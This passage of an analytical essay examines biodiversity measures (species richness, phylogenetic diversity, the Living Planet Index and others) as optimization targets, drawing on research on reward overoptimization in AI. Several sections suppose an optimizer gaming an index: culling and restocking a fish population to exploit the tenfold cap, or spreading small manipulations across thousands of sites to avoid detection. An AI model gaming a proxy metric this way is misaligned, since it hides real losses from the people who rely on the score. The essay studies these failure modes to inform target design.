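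Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. The possible behaviors in one of these worlds form a shape with flat faces, like a cut gem. Training moves the agent in a straight line toward higher proxy reward until it meets a face, then along that face. If the proxy and the goal point in roughly the same direction, the straight part of the path improves both, but moving along the face can take the agent away from the goal. The researchers also tested a rule that stops training before any true reward within an assumed distance of the proxy could start to fall. It prevented every drop, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 percent, depending on the world.

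Language models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in experiments that true reward first rises and then falls as optimization takes a model further from its starting point. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much the proxy's training data matters. They had a large model, serving as the true judge, compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller models on the comparisons to serve as proxies. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would require about a trillion comparisons.

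The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not cover adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. The paper warns that its curves may not hold for models that can.

### Where the results stop applying

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere. An index that counts ten too many species at every site still ranks the sites correctly.

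The theorem about omitted attributes does not hold when those attributes support the ones in the proxy. Suppose each hectare of wetland on the island needs half a hectare of forest uphill to keep its water clean. The highest index score now comes from 240 hectares of wetland, 540 of meadow and 120 of forest. The true value is 49.7, which is higher than at the starting point, even though the index still omits the forest. But the planner keeps only as much forest as the wetland needs, and would clear that too if a small filtration plant could do the same job.

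Spare land gives the forest weaker protection. If part of the island were bare, the planner could add wetland and meadow there without touching the forest, but an open-ended index would still reward clearing the trees once the bare land ran out. The forest is safer if it doesn't compete with the other habitats, for instance because it grows on slopes too steep for wetland or meadow. The planner then gains nothing by clearing it, but also has no reason to protect it from fire.

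Weak optimization can help, as in the first step of the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small changes help if the proxy consists of the attributes that currently give people the most value per unit of resource, and if the optimizer sacrifices other attributes only when this raises the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes catastrophe unless its designers provide a prohibitive amount of information about what they want, but that a suitably restrained agent can do better than no optimization. Their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption for landscapes, since someone who values one marsh will probably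 value a similar one nearby. Marklund and colleagues argue that the problem persists when similar outcomes share a value, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to reduce true value, so they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. The island's planner sees only the index, which climbs from 20 to 42.4 with no sign that true value peaked along the way. A survey of the forest would reveal the decline, so the argument is strongest where nobody measures what the index omits, or where the loss is irreversible by the time anyone does.

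## Species richness, phylogenetic diversity and functional diversity

Species richness, the number of species present in a stated area, is the simplest and most widely used biodiversity index. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) found 19,174 policy documents and reports from 1985 to 2023 that mention it. The data are fairly easy to collect, and the result is easy to understand. But a count of 50 bird species doesn't show how rare those birds are elsewhere or how many of each there are, so an optimizer can raise the count while replacing rare species with common ones or shrinking populations. Phylogenetic diversity adds information about how distantly the species are related, and functional diversity adds information about how much they differ in traits such as size and diet.

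### Local gains and global losses

Species richness depends on the area surveyed. Ecologists call the number of species at a single site alpha diversity and the total across a landscape gamma diversity, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose ten islands each have 20 snail species that live nowhere else. Trading ships accidentally carry the same 30 mainland species to every island, and five native species die out on each.

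| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Species on each island | 20 | 45 |
| Species across the ten islands | 200 | 180 |
| These snail species in the whole world | 230 | 180 |

Every island now has more than twice as many species as before, but 50 species are extinct. A program that targeted the average number of species per island would import the mainland snails, whereas one that targeted the world total would try to keep them out.

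Fletcher and colleagues criticize local richness because estimates of it are unreliable, don't account for which species are present, and give little information about whether those species will last. Surveyors miss species, and they find more the longer they look. Statistical models can correct for this, but they estimate rare species partly from data on common ones. Statisticians therefore often recommend leaving rare species out when judging whether a conservation measure worked, although conservationists worry about these species most.

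Richness also responds faster to gains than to losses. The count rises when one individual of a new species arrives, but it falls only when every member of a resident species has disappeared. When an environment changes quickly, surveys tend to record arrivals before extinctions, so richness can hold steady or rise while most species decline.

Species richness doesn't account for which species are present, so it can be a misleading measure of restoration. On an abandoned farm in northeast England, the goal was to restore woodland habitats. Over 33 years the land turned to shrubland, and woodland birds became more numerous and more varied, but total bird richness fell because farmland birds left. A species count alone would have made the project look like a failure. Richness also doesn't show whether species will last. Fletcher and colleagues point to farms in Costa Rica where many bird species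 occur but are often less likely to breed than in nearby protected areas.

### Three disputes about conservation

Fletcher and colleagues argue that these weaknesses have prolonged three scientific disputes. One is over whether local biodiversity is declining. A worldwide analysis of plant surveys found no net change in richness over time, which seems to contradict the widespread alarm about the state of nature. But we would expect richness to stay steady if new species are counted soon after they arrive and declining species are counted until they disappear. Studies that include abundance often find declines.

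Researchers also disagree about the effects of fragmentation, the breaking up of a given amount of habitat into smaller pieces. Some studies find more species in fragmented landscapes. Fletcher and colleagues object that "habitat" means different things for different species in a community. A map of forest fragments shows the habitat of a forest specialist, but a generalist also lives between the fragments, and a grassland bird lives only between them. When researchers map habitat according to each species' needs, apparent benefits of fragmentation often turn out to be harms.

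The last dispute is over how to grow food. Under land sharing, farmers use gentle, low-yield methods over a large area. Under land sparing, they farm a smaller area intensively and leave the rest wild. In southwestern Ghana, plots with lower yields had more bird species, but low-yield farming needs more land to produce the same food, so it clears more forest. Fletcher and colleagues report that, at the region's 2007 level of food production, relying on low-yield farming would leave almost half of the bird species with populations at least 50 percent below what they would be without farming. With high-yield farming and spared forest, no species would fall that far. This case is especially damaging to richness because, for the same birds, counting species on each plot would favor sharing, while estimating population sizes would favor sparing.

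### The dire wolf

Counting species also requires a definition of a species. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, an American biotechnology company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator extinct for more than 10,000 years. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from fossils, made 20 edits to the DNA of gray wolf cells, and cloned three pups from the edited cells. The company argued that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can count as one. Wild dog specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature answered that the pups were neither dire wolves nor suitable substitutes.

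The world gained a mammal species if species are defined by appearance, but only three unusual gray wolves if they are defined by ancestry or the genome as a whole. Some biologists defend each definition, so an optimizer maximizing the species count could choose the one based on appearance without making a plain factual error. It could then raise the count by editing a common animal to resemble an extinct relative, which might cost far less than protecting a rainforest. Rolston would not count even a perfect genetic copy as the same species, because he defines a species as an unbroken line of living descent.

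### Measuring the tree of life

Phylogenetic diversity gives more weight to species with few close relatives. The biologist Daniel Faith introduced it in 1992. *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (Wicke and Mooers, 2026) defines it as the total length of the branches that connect a set of species to the root of their evolutionary tree. A branch shared by several species counts only once.

Consider a tree of six birds: an ostrich, a parrot and four finches. The lengths below are illustrative, in millions of years.

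| Branch | Length |
|---|---|
| Root to the ostrich | 100 |
| Root to the common ancestor of the parrot and the finches | 40 |
| That ancestor to the parrot | 60 |
| That ancestor to the common ancestor of the finches | 55 |
| Common ancestor of the finches to each finch | 5 |

A reserve with all four finches has a phylogenetic diversity of 40 + 55 + (4 × 5) = 115. A reserve with only the ostrich and the parrot has half as many species but scores 100 + 40 + 60 = 200. If the budget covers only three species, the best choice is the ostrich, the parrot and any one finch, for a score of 260. Saving the other three finches would add only 15, so the extinction of half the species on the tree could reduce total phylogenetic diversity by as little as 5 percent.

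Wicke and Mooers note that when every species costs the same to save, a planner can find the best set by repeatedly adding whichever species contributes the most new branch length. The problem becomes NP-hard when costs differ or when species depend on each other for food, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025), which studies such problems, calls maximizing phylogenetic diversity the standard but imperfect way to measure a set's biological diversity.

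Branch lengths matter to most people only as a proxy for the features of species. Faith used them because related species inherit shared features, so species from distant branches should together have a wider range of features, including ones nobody has studied. Conservationists call the possible future benefits of such features option value. The argument is exact in a simple model where features arise along the branches and never disappear. But evolution also removes features, as when snakes lost their legs. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* (2023) cites a proof that, once features can disappear, the number of features differs from phylogenetic diversity on all but trivial trees.

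Branch lengths are estimates. Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, describes simulations in which the estimated age of the same group ranged from 3 to 30 million years, depending on the assumed pace of evolution. In another study, researchers ranked 100 simulated communities by phylogenetic diversity, and estimation errors wrongly put eight or nine communities in or out of the top ten. For some Australian plants, measuring branches in time instead of evolutionary change moved the areas of highest diversity to entirely different parts of the continent. An optimizer that could choose among defensible trees might therefore raise its score without any change in the ecosystem.

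The best-known practical use of these ideas is the Zoological Society of London's EDGE of Existence program, which prioritizes species that are both evolutionarily distinct and endangered. Its current formula multiplies a species' probability of extinction by the branch length that its survival is expected to save. This expected length is the sum of the lengths of all branches between the species and the root, each multiplied by the probability that all other species descended from it die out.

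On the bird tree, suppose the parrot has a 10 percent chance of extinction and each finch a 50 percent chance. The expected saving from one finch is

5 + (55 × 0.5³) + (40 × 0.5³ × 0.1) = 12.4,

and multiplying by the finch's own risk of 0.5 gives a score of 6.2. If the risk for every finch rises to 90 percent, the score jumps to 43, because any one of them may become the last of its line. This is sensible for deciding where help is most urgent, but it would make a poor reward. A zoo whose funding depended on the total score of its animals would earn more as their wild relatives came closer to extinction.

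### Whether old branches capture useful traits

Functional diversity is the spread of traits among a set of species. One common way to measure it is to plot each species as a point, with one axis per trait, and calculate the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. With a single trait, this volume is the range of the trait's values. If the trait is body mass, the smallest and largest land mammals together have the same functional diversity as all the thousands of land mammal species.

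Biologists lack trait data for most species, so many have hoped that protecting phylogenetic diversity would also protect functional diversity. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, call this hope the phylogenetic gambit. They tested it on 4,616 mammals, 9,993 birds and 1,536 tropical fish, grouped by family and by region. The traits they used for mammals and birds were body mass, diet, time of activity and foraging height. From each group they selected the most phylogenetically diverse sets of species, then compared the functional diversity of these sets with that of random sets and of the most functionally diverse set they could find.

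On average, the phylogenetically chosen sets achieved 18 percent of the possible improvement in functional diversity over random sets. For example, if random sets had a functional diversity of 40 and the best set had 90, the phylogenetically chosen set would have 49. The average result was better than chance in 88 percent of the groups. But individual sets varied a good deal, and in 36 percent of one-to-one comparisons the phylogenetically chosen set had less functional diversity than a random one.

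Mazel and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. In the Sahara, the cheetah and a small desert cat are fairly close relatives, so a program that maximizes phylogenetic diversity tends to keep only one of them. If it drops the cheetah, it loses an unusual combination of traits. In New Guinea, many bats diverged long ago but still live in much the same way. The program keeps them all, although they add little functional diversity.

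Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019) reply in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* that the test used the wrong goal. Faith wanted to preserve features of every kind, and four ecological traits are a tiny sample of them. For example, nobody would have listed the substance in Tasmanian devil milk that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria as an important mammal trait. Owen and colleagues also warn against choosing species region by region. They studied 94 threatened corals across 141 reef regions, supposing that each region protected a fixed number of its most distinctive species. No region would choose any of 22 of these corals unless that number was at least ten. Every region could therefore score well while a coral went extinct globally.

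In their *Reply* (2019), Mazel and colleagues say that they never proposed abandoning phylogenetic diversity and that their results were similar when they analyzed whole families worldwide. They accept that other traits might give different results, but want tests rather than anecdotes about venom and milk. Cardillo sees a deeper problem with Owen and colleagues' position, because if the goal includes unknown features, critics can dismiss any test for leaving some out. Some evidence favors the gambit. In South Africa's Cape region, phylogenetic diversity was better than a count of plant groups at predicting where economically and medicinally useful plants grow.

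Even the favorable results give only limited reassurance to anyone choosing an optimization target, because beating a random choice is a low standard and an average gain of 18 percent leaves most of the possible improvement unachieved.

### Noah's Ark

All the measures so far ignore what it costs to save a species. The economist Martin Weitzman took up this problem in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), which imagines Noah with a limited budget and a list of species in danger. Weitzman's formula gives each species a priority R:

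R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

where D is the species' distinctiveness, U is the value people place on it directly, ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival that protection would bring, and C is the cost of that protection. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) illustrates U with the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats. Noah loads the species in order of R until the budget runs out.

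Suppose the ostrich has a distinctiveness of 100 and a direct value of 20, and a million dollars would raise its chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Its priority is (100 + 20) × 0.05 = 6 per million dollars. If a finch has a distinctiveness of 5 and the same direct value, but a million dollars would raise its chance of survival by 40 points, its priority is (5 + 20) × 0.4 = 10. The finch ranks higher, although the ostrich's extinction would lose far more evolutionary history.

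The best plan in Weitzman's model is extreme, giving full protection to some species, partial protection to at most one, and none to the rest. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, point out that Weitzman's ranking only approximates this plan and ignores how species affect each other. They think the ranking suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a living habitat. Adding interactions can reverse the order. If an owl and the vole it eats are about equally valuable, the vole may deserve priority, because saving voles also feeds owls. The best plan is still extreme with interactions included, so some species get no protection.

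The term U in Weitzman's formula represents values other than variety. In the earlier *What to Preserve* (1993), Weitzman observed that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful or inspiring. Separating D from U makes this distinction explicit. But someone must still decide how much beauty equals a million years of evolution, and a small change in that weighting can change which species are chosen for protection.

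### Diversity that allows for similarity

A different family of measures takes account of how common each species is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the proportions of individuals that belong to each species, the Hill number of order q is

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where the sum covers only the species present. The result is an effective number of species: ten equally common species score 10. The setting q determines how much rare species matter. At q = 0 every species counts equally and D is simply richness, while at very high q only the most common species matters. (At q = 1 the formula breaks down, and ecologists use the value that D approaches as q gets close to 1.)

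The value of q can change which of two places scores as more diverse. In one hypothetical wood, 85 percent of the birds are pigeons and three other species make up 5 percent each. Another wood has three equally common species. At q = 0 the first wood scores 4 and the second scores 3. At q = 2 the first wood's score falls to 1.4, while the second's stays at 3.

Hill numbers treat all species as equally different, so ten kinds of grass count the same as ten wildly different plants. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, study a version that corrects this. For each pair of species, someone supplies a similarity Z, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Each species then has an "ordinariness" z, the average similarity between it and an individual picked at random:

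zᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ.

The diversity of the community is

D = (p₁z₁^(q−1) + p₂z₂^(q−1) + … + pₙzₙ^(q−1))^(1/(1 − q)),

again counting only the species present. Diversity is high when the average individual is not very ordinary. If no species resembles any other, each z equals p and the formula gives the Hill number.

Leinster and Meckes ask which mix of a fixed list of species has the highest diversity when the proportions can be chosen freely. They prove that at least one mix maximizes D for every q at once, and that the maximum value is the same for every q. In such a mix, all the species present are equally ordinary. Averaging equal numbers gives the same result however one weights them, so D does not change with q. In any other mix, D stays level or falls as q rises. So if a mix with a constant D has the highest D at a low q, it also has the highest D at every higher q.

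Their example is a pond with one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. The frog species have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. Let x be the proportion of newts, and split the rest equally between the frog species. The ordinariness of the newt is x + 0.4(1 − x), and that of each frog species is 0.4x + 0.95(1 − x), where 0.95 is the average of 1 and 0.9. Diversity is highest when the two are equal, which gives 0.478 for the newt, 0.261 for each frog species, and a diversity of 1.46. Newts make up nearly half of the animals because the two frog species are so similar that they count as little more than one.

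The theorem means that people who disagree about the importance of rare species can still agree on the ideal mix, which then depends entirely on how similar the species are judged to be. The theorem also assumes that any mix is achievable. If the climate or the food web rules out some mixes, the best of those that remain may again depend on q.

The formula uses only proportions, so if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same, as Leinster and Meckes point out. A pond with 46 animals in the best proportions would score the same as one with 46 million in the same proportions. An optimizer would not improve its score by preventing the fire, and if the forest's proportions were wrong, burning the surplus trees might be an easier way to raise the score than planting more of the scarce ones.

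### When the best mix leaves a species out

Maximizing diversity can require removing a species. Suppose three finch species have small, medium and large beaks. The medium-beaked species has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. With equal numbers of all three, the diversity at q = 2 is 1.29. It reaches its maximum of 1.43 when half the finches are small-beaked, half are large-beaked and none are medium-beaked. Adding medium-beaked finches to that community lowers its diversity because they are more similar, on average, to the community than the small-beaked or large-beaked finches are.

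Leinster and Meckes defend this result with a forest of one oak species and ten pine species, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so it seems reasonable that diversity should fall. If so, removing it must raise diversity. They argue that anyone shocked by this must highly value the distinctions between pine species, and should express that by choosing low similarities. If the similarities are low enough, the most diverse mix keeps every species.

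The defense is fair as an account of what diversity means, since a forest can become more varied by losing a pine species, but it is less reassuring about using diversity as a goal. One guarantee that no species will vanish requires the similarity between every two species to be below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of species. For a forest with 1,001 species, that means below one in a thousand, so the guarantee applies only if even two pine species are treated as almost completely different. Higher similarities may also be safe, but one would have to check.

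When similarities come from an evolutionary tree, maximizing diversity never eliminates a species. Leinster and Meckes suggest defining the similarity of two living species as the share of evolutionary time that passed before they split. No species can then be halfway between two others, as the medium finch is. If a species shares 80 percent of its history with each of two others, those two must share at least 80 percent with each other. Every species also has some history of its own since its last split, so leaving it out lowers the maximum diversity.

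An ecosystem can keep every species and still become unrecognizable. On the bird tree above, the ostrich has a similarity of 0 to every other bird, the parrot 0.4 to each finch, and the finches 0.95 to each other. The highest-scoring mix is 41 percent ostriches, 29 percent parrots and about 8 percent for each finch species. A habitat with far more finches than ostriches would score lower, even if that is what the food supply can support.

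### What would score highest

Suppose an optimizer could also choose where organisms live and create new ones. The most promising strategy would depend on the measure.

| Target | A strategy that would score very high |
|---|---|
| Local richness | A crowded zoo and botanical garden on the site, restocked whenever a species dies out |
| Worldwide richness | A collection with a few members of every living species, plus as many engineered species as the counting rules allow |
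| Phylogenetic diversity | A collection that covers every branch of the tree, starting with the most isolated species if money is short |
| Functional diversity (trait volume) | A few organisms with the most extreme combinations of traits, including engineered ones |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity | A small, carefully balanced collection of species that are as different as possible |

Phylogenetic diversity is the hardest of these to inflate with engineered organisms if branch lengths measure time. No laboratory can produce a lineage with a separate history of 100 million years, and a species created today would add almost nothing. With a fixed tree and no shortage of money, the optimizer would keep every existing species, a better result than most of the other targets guarantee. The measure is easier to inflate if branch lengths represent genetic change, because rewriting an organism's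 DNA would then lengthen its branch. Mislabeling organisms can also inflate it. A tree based on the DNA of Colossal's gene-edited pups would place them among gray wolves, but recording them as dire wolves would restore a branch several million years long.

Even the best of these collections could be kept indoors. If storing a species' frozen cells counts as having the species, a gene bank would be cheaper still, and a seed vault could hold more plant species than any forest. Such a bank would preserve much of the variety that Faith and Weitzman wanted to keep, and it could save a species that would otherwise vanish. But its contents would not renew the soil, live wild or continue the history of a particular place, and people who loved a forest could not walk among them. Frozen cells do not pass on a form of life, so Rolston's lineages would continue only if someone revived the cells.

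The welfare of animals in a living collection would not affect the score. Their number would not matter either, beyond the minimum needed to keep each species going or to set the right proportions. A rule that only self-sustaining wild populations count would exclude collections kept in freezers and zoos. Applying that rule would require knowing how many animals there are and whether their numbers are falling, and none of these measures includes that information.

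## Population abundance and the Living Planet Index

The Living Planet Index measures whether populations are growing or shrinking, which species counts leave out. The Zoological Society of London manages it with the conservation organization WWF. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) reports an average decline of 73 percent in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians between 1970 and 2022.

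### How the index works

For the purposes of the index, a population is a group of animals of one species that researchers have monitored consistently in one place. Their records may be head counts, densities or stand-ins such as the number of nests. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, describe the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For each population, analysts estimate a size N for every year between the first and last record. With six or more records they fit a smooth curve. With fewer, they assume a constant rate of change from one record to the next.
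2. They take the logarithm of each year's growth, d = log₁₀(N next year / N this year). A population that doubles gets +0.3, one that halves gets −0.3, and one that stays level gets 0. A change of more than tenfold in one year counts as tenfold, so d stays between −1 and +1.
3. They average d over the populations of each species, then over the species in each group (birds, mammals, fish, or reptiles and amphibians together) within each of the world's large biogeographic regions.
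4. They combine the groups within a region, and then the regions, giving more weight to those with more known species. Land, fresh water and sea count equally.
5. They multiply the previous year's index by 10 to the power of the overall average. The index starts at 1 in 1970.

Averaging logarithms is a way to take a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. In a geometric mean, a doubling exactly cancels a halving. Zero has no logarithm, so when a population's record contains a zero, analysts add 1 percent of the population's mean size to every value in that record.

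The Living Planet Index uses weights because North America and Europe supply far more data than the species-rich tropics. In African fresh waters, for example, fish carry 59 percent of the weight and mammals less than 1 percent. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) found a decline of 58 percent between 1970 and 2012 with weights and 20 percent without them.

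### What the 73 percent means

The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50 percent of them declined, 43 percent increased and 7 percent were stable. These shares are compatible with an average decline of 73 percent because the average depends on the size of each change, not only its direction.

Suppose a region has ten populations of 1,000 animals each. Over several years, one falls to 1 percent of its original size and the other nine stay level. The geometric mean of the ten ratios of final to initial size is 0.01^(1/10) = 0.63, so an unweighted index falls by about 37 percent, although the region has lost only 9.9 percent of its animals.

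If the 43 percent in the real data had all doubled, each population in the declining half would have to shrink by 96 percent to bring an unweighted index down by 73 percent. The actual declines need not be that steep, because the index gives heavy weight to some of the groups with the largest shares of strongly declining populations, such as the reptiles and amphibians of Central and South America.

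The figure therefore does not mean that the world has lost 73 percent of its animals, that 73 percent of species are extinct, or that 73 percent of populations are declining, though Ritchie notes that such claims regularly appear in headlines. The change from 69 percent in the 2022 edition to 73 percent in the 2024 edition also does not show what happened between the two, because the team recalculates the whole line from 1970 for each edition with a different set of populations. The latest set has 14 percent more populations from Africa than the previous one.

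The index can also stay level when the total number of animals falls sharply. If one population grows from 10 to 100 while another falls from 10,000 to 1,000, the base-10 logarithms of the changes are +1 and −1, which average to 0. The index does not change, even though there are 8,910 fewer animals. *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance* (Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho, 2022) gives an example in which the index falls while the total stays the same. If two populations start with 100 animals each, and one grows to 190 while the other falls to 10, the index drops by 56 percent.

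### Whether a few populations drive the decline

In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) asked whether the decline in the Living Planet Index is widespread or concentrated in a few populations. Across the 14,700 populations they used, the index had fallen by more than half. When they left out the 354 fastest-declining populations, 2.4 percent of the total, it rose slightly. They then used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones, and found that about 1 percent of populations belonged to clusters of extreme decline and 0.4 percent to clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6 percent showed no average global trend, though three groups in the Indo-Pacific (land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals) were clearly in broad decline.

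Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, objected that excluding only the most steeply declining populations gives the fastest-growing ones too much influence. When they removed 1.55 percent of populations from each extreme, the overall decline changed only from 67 to 65 percent. They had to remove 43 percent of the data before the decline disappeared.

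Leung and colleagues showed in their reply to Murali and colleagues that this evidence is not decisive, because balanced trimming gives much the same result whether the decline is widespread or concentrated. They simulated 10,000 populations, of which 5 percent declined extremely, 2.5 percent grew extremely and the rest were stable on average. The simulated index fell by 56 percent, and a slight decline remained even after they trimmed 45 percent of the data equally from both ends. Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022) also criticize the model in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, arguing that the same method would fail to detect the trend in global warming.

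The populations with the steepest recorded declines may really be collapsing, in which case their influence on the index is justified. But extreme trends occur mostly in populations with few records, so some of these trends could be measurement errors.

### The dispute over mathematical bias

In *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, Buschke, Hagan and colleagues (2021) reported that random fluctuations lower the index even when populations are stable overall. In *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) reject that criticism, arguing that the populations simulated in the 2021 paper were drifting toward extinction, so the index should have fallen. They think the bias has other causes.

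Short records are one source of false declines in the index. Suppose a stable population has three animals, and surveyors sometimes miscount by two. One pair of surveys goes from 3 to 5 and another from 3 to 1. The errors are equally large, but the ratios are 1.67 and 0.33, and their geometric mean is 0.75, so the index shows a 25 percent decline. Fitting a smooth curve to longer records dampens such errors, but this isn't done for records with fewer than six entries.

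Zeros in the population records have a larger effect. Researchers rarely start monitoring a species where it is absent, so zeros are more common at the end of a record than at the beginning. When Toszogyova and colleagues left them out, the index ended at 52 percent of its 1970 level instead of 33 percent.

Sparse data from the 1970s can also distort all later values of the index, because each year's value is the previous year's multiplied by the estimated change. From 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the land reptiles and amphibians of the Palearctic, the region that includes Europe and northern Asia. Removing its four records changed the region's index from a 17 percent decline to a 72 percent rise.

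The index team replies to the critics in McRae, Marconi and colleagues (2025), *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. The team had already dropped the viper in 2020. It points out that the critics switched off the tenfold cap, which exaggerated the effect of their changes. It also recalculated the index with start years of 1980, 1990 and 2000. The yearly decline was always between 2.5 and 2.8 percent, so poor data from the 1970s cannot explain it. The team's main objection is that removing zeros and short records, as the critics do, eliminates 79 percent of the land populations in Central and South America but only 18 percent of those in the Palearctic, which leaves an index dominated by places where recent declines have been milder.

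Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova respond that the team's main choices all make the index decline more steeply than the alternatives would. But they concede that they cannot say whether real declines are less severe than the index shows, and the team agrees that nobody has a true trend to compare it with. Murali and colleagues suspect that real declines are more severe, because monitored populations are inside protected areas more often than chance would predict.

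The size of the decline is therefore uncertain by tens of percentage points. Its direction is better supported, because measures of extinction risk and intactness also indicate that biodiversity is declining. Some conservation scientists would still rather not use the index. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, call it misleading and expect it to harm conservation in practice.

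### What an optimizer would do

If a program's only target is the index and the list of monitored populations is fixed, it can raise the index with the fewest additional animals by increasing very small populations. Growing from 10 to 100 takes 90 more animals and growing from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000, but both add 1 to the base-10 logarithm. Up to a point, this is what a conservationist would want, because the smallest populations are usually the most likely to disappear. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the geometric mean partly because falling numbers give early warning of extinction.

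The weights would also steer the program toward some populations over others. In the public data that McRae and colleagues analyzed, land reptiles and amphibians carry 48 percent of the weight for Central and South America, shared among 225 populations. Land birds carry 38 percent of the weight for North America, shared among 2,233 populations. A frog population in the first region therefore counts about 13 times as much in its regional index as a bird population in the second. The difference arises because fewer monitored populations share the weight, not because frogs are more valuable.

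With enough control, the program could redesign whole landscapes. Suppose land is the only limit, no two populations can share it, and each animal of population i needs cᵢ hectares. If the population's weight in the index is wᵢ and the total area is L, the highest index comes from

Nᵢ = wᵢ × L / cᵢ,

so each population gets a share of the land equal to its weight. The reason is that one more hectare raises a population's weighted logarithm in proportion to wᵢ divided by the land it already has. If that ratio were higher for one population than for another, moving a hectare to it would raise the index.

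This plan keeps every monitored population, which maximizing some diversity measures would not guarantee. But the formula contains no population sizes from 1970, so maximizing the index would give the program no reason to restore the mix of animals that lived then, even though the index measures change since that year.

A program that optimized the index would give no land to unmonitored populations, because they have a weight of zero. The 2024 edition covered between 2 and 16 percent of the known species in each vertebrate group, and no plants or invertebrates. The program would keep meadows and beetles only as food and shelter for the monitored animals, and might replace them with feed pellets and nest boxes if those cost less. Importing foreign species would not raise the index, which has included only native ones since 2024.

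The way the index is calculated allows it to rise without any lasting change in nature. Suppose a lake holds the only monitored population of a fish species. The program culls it from 10,000 to 10 in one year, then restocks it to 100, 1,000 and finally 10,000 over the next three. The crash has a base-10 logarithm of −3, but the index caps yearly changes at tenfold, so it counts as only −1. Each year of restocking counts as a full +1. The lake ends with as many fish as before, but it contributes to the index as if the population had grown a hundredfold. In an unweighted index of ten populations, with the other nine unchanged, this would raise the score by 58 percent. Fitting a smooth curve to the data might have reduced the effect, but five yearly records are too few for that.

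The index's treatment of zeros also allows a gentler form of manipulation. Releasing 50 native toads at a monitored pond that had none would count as a tenfold increase. The index team routinely looks for and removes single populations with undue influence, so it would probably catch manipulation at one site. Manipulation at thousands of sites, each with a small effect, would be much harder to notice.

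### Total abundance and total biomass

A total count of animals would have shown the 8,910 that the index missed. In their reply to Puurtinen and colleagues, Leung and colleagues agree that the index does not measure abundance, but they point out that a total would not change if one species doubled while another, equally numerous, went extinct. The existing database could not supply a total anyway, because its studies use different units, such as nests and animals per hectare.

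Biomass, the combined weight of living things, is another candidate. Consider a 1,000-hectare reserve that can hold frogs, which weigh 20 grams and need 0.01 hectares each, and deer, which weigh 60 kilograms and need 5 hectares each. The two species cannot share land, and they count equally in the index.

| Target | Frogs | Deer | Total animals | Total biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric-mean index | 50,000 | 100 | 50,100 | 7,000 kg |
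| Total abundance | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 2,000 kg |
| Total biomass | 0 | 200 | 200 | 12,000 kg |

Maximizing either total eliminates a species because both are simple sums, like the additive score that was highest when a whole island was turned into wetland. Under the geometric mean, each additional deer adds less than the one before, and the last few remaining deer contribute more than thousands of frogs.

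Widening the totals to cover more of life would not solve this. A count of all animals would favor the smallest ones, such as microscopic worms, just as a count of all organisms would favor bacteria. Plants make up most of the world's biomass, so a program maximizing total biomass would favor dense stands of large trees, and it could lose every bird in them with almost no drop in its score. If the target covered only animals but included domestic ones, adding cattle and farmed fish might be the easiest way to raise it. The program could even raise biomass without any births, by feeding the 200 deer until each weighed twice as much.

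## More wildlife and the suffering of wild animals

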